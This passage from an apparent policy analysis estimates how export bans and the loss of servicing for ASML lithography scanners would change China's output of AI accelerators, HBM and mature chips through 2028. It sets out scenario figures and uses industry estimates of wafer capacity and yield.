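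Of the two middle columns, the high one uses SemiAnalysis's figures of 60,000 wafers a month and 69 good dies per wafer. The low one uses Nikkei's 20,000 wafers a month and a yield of 20%, or 29 good dies per wafer. The memory limit of about 1 million accelerators comes from Epoch AI's projection for 2028, which assumes only Chinese HBM is available.

| Case | Working scanners | Accelerators, high logic supply | Accelerators, low logic supply | Output after the memory limit |
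|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 492 | 4.7 million | 0.65 million | 0.65–1.0 million |
| No new scanners | 350 | 3.3 million | 0.46 million | 0.46–1.0 million |
| No scanners or servicing | 253 | 2.4 million | 0.34 million | 0.34–1.0 million |
| Resumed sales of restricted models | 492 | 5.1 million | 0.72 million | 0.72–1.0 million |

If the high estimates of SMIC's capacity and yield are right, none of the four policies changes the number of AI accelerators China makes by 2028, because memory supply limits production under all of them. If the low estimates are right, ending both sales and servicing cuts output by almost half. The dispute over these estimates therefore matters more to this forecast than any dispute over how many scanners ASML ships.

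Huawei's shipments should soon help show whether the low estimates of SMIC's output are right. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, after which Huawei would depend on SMIC. If the low estimates are right, SMIC could supply dies for only about 460,000 Ascend 950s in half a year. If Huawei ships close to 930,000 accelerators in the second half of 2026, those estimates are probably too low, unless Huawei had more TSMC dies left than expected.

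Even under the low estimates, Beijing could protect AI chip production by giving it more than a third of the advanced wafers. Making a million accelerators would take about 14,000 wafers a month, almost exactly what the reduced fleet of machines could process after two years without servicing. Huawei's phones would then lose nearly all their supply of advanced Chinese chips.

The gap between the first two rows would be smaller if Chinese fabs bought heavily before a ban. Chinese-made scanners would also narrow it, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has disclosed how fast or precise they are. If Aishengna delivers all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027, and each does half the work of an ASML scanner, they would add as much capacity as about 12 ASML scanners.

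Scanners are likely to matter more after 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to keep growing quickly to 2030, but warns that its projections are upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run short first. A ban that took effect in 2027 might therefore have little visible effect on AI chips for two years and a large effect later. The ban would also affect memory, because CXMT needs immersion scanners to make DRAM. CXMT could maintain HBM output for a while by making less ordinary memory, since HBM uses only about 9% of its wafers in 2026 and is expected to use 20% in 2028.

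### Mature chips and ordinary memory

Mature chips do not need HBM, so losing scanners could reduce their output more directly. The effect would vary by chip. Fabs print the simplest ones, such as many power and control chips, entirely on dry machines, but a 28-nanometre chip needs immersion for some layers. If each wafer needs ten immersion exposures, one immersion scanner can support about 12,000 wafers a month.

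China may have many more scanners than its chip output requires. Suppose SMIC's advanced lines use 50 scanners and CXMT uses 37, enough for 300,000 DRAM wafers a month at 15 immersion exposures each. More than 260 scanners would remain. If they all made 28-nanometre chips, they could in theory process over 3 million wafers a month. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, processes about 1.3 million wafers of all kinds a month, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Foreign-owned fabs and flash memory makers use some of the remaining scanners, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Either many scanners are idle or in storage, or fabs process far fewer wafers per scanner than the formula implies. If many are idle, China could lose a few dozen without much effect on its supply of mature chips.

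A shift towards advanced chips could reduce that supply sooner. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has traditionally made mature chips. Heise online reports that it can now make 7-nanometre-class chips and may produce several thousand such wafers a month by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware attributes Hua Hong's move into advanced chips to pressure from central and regional authorities. Where scanners limit output, each 7-nanometre wafer displaces four to ten 28-nanometre wafers because it uses as much scanner time.
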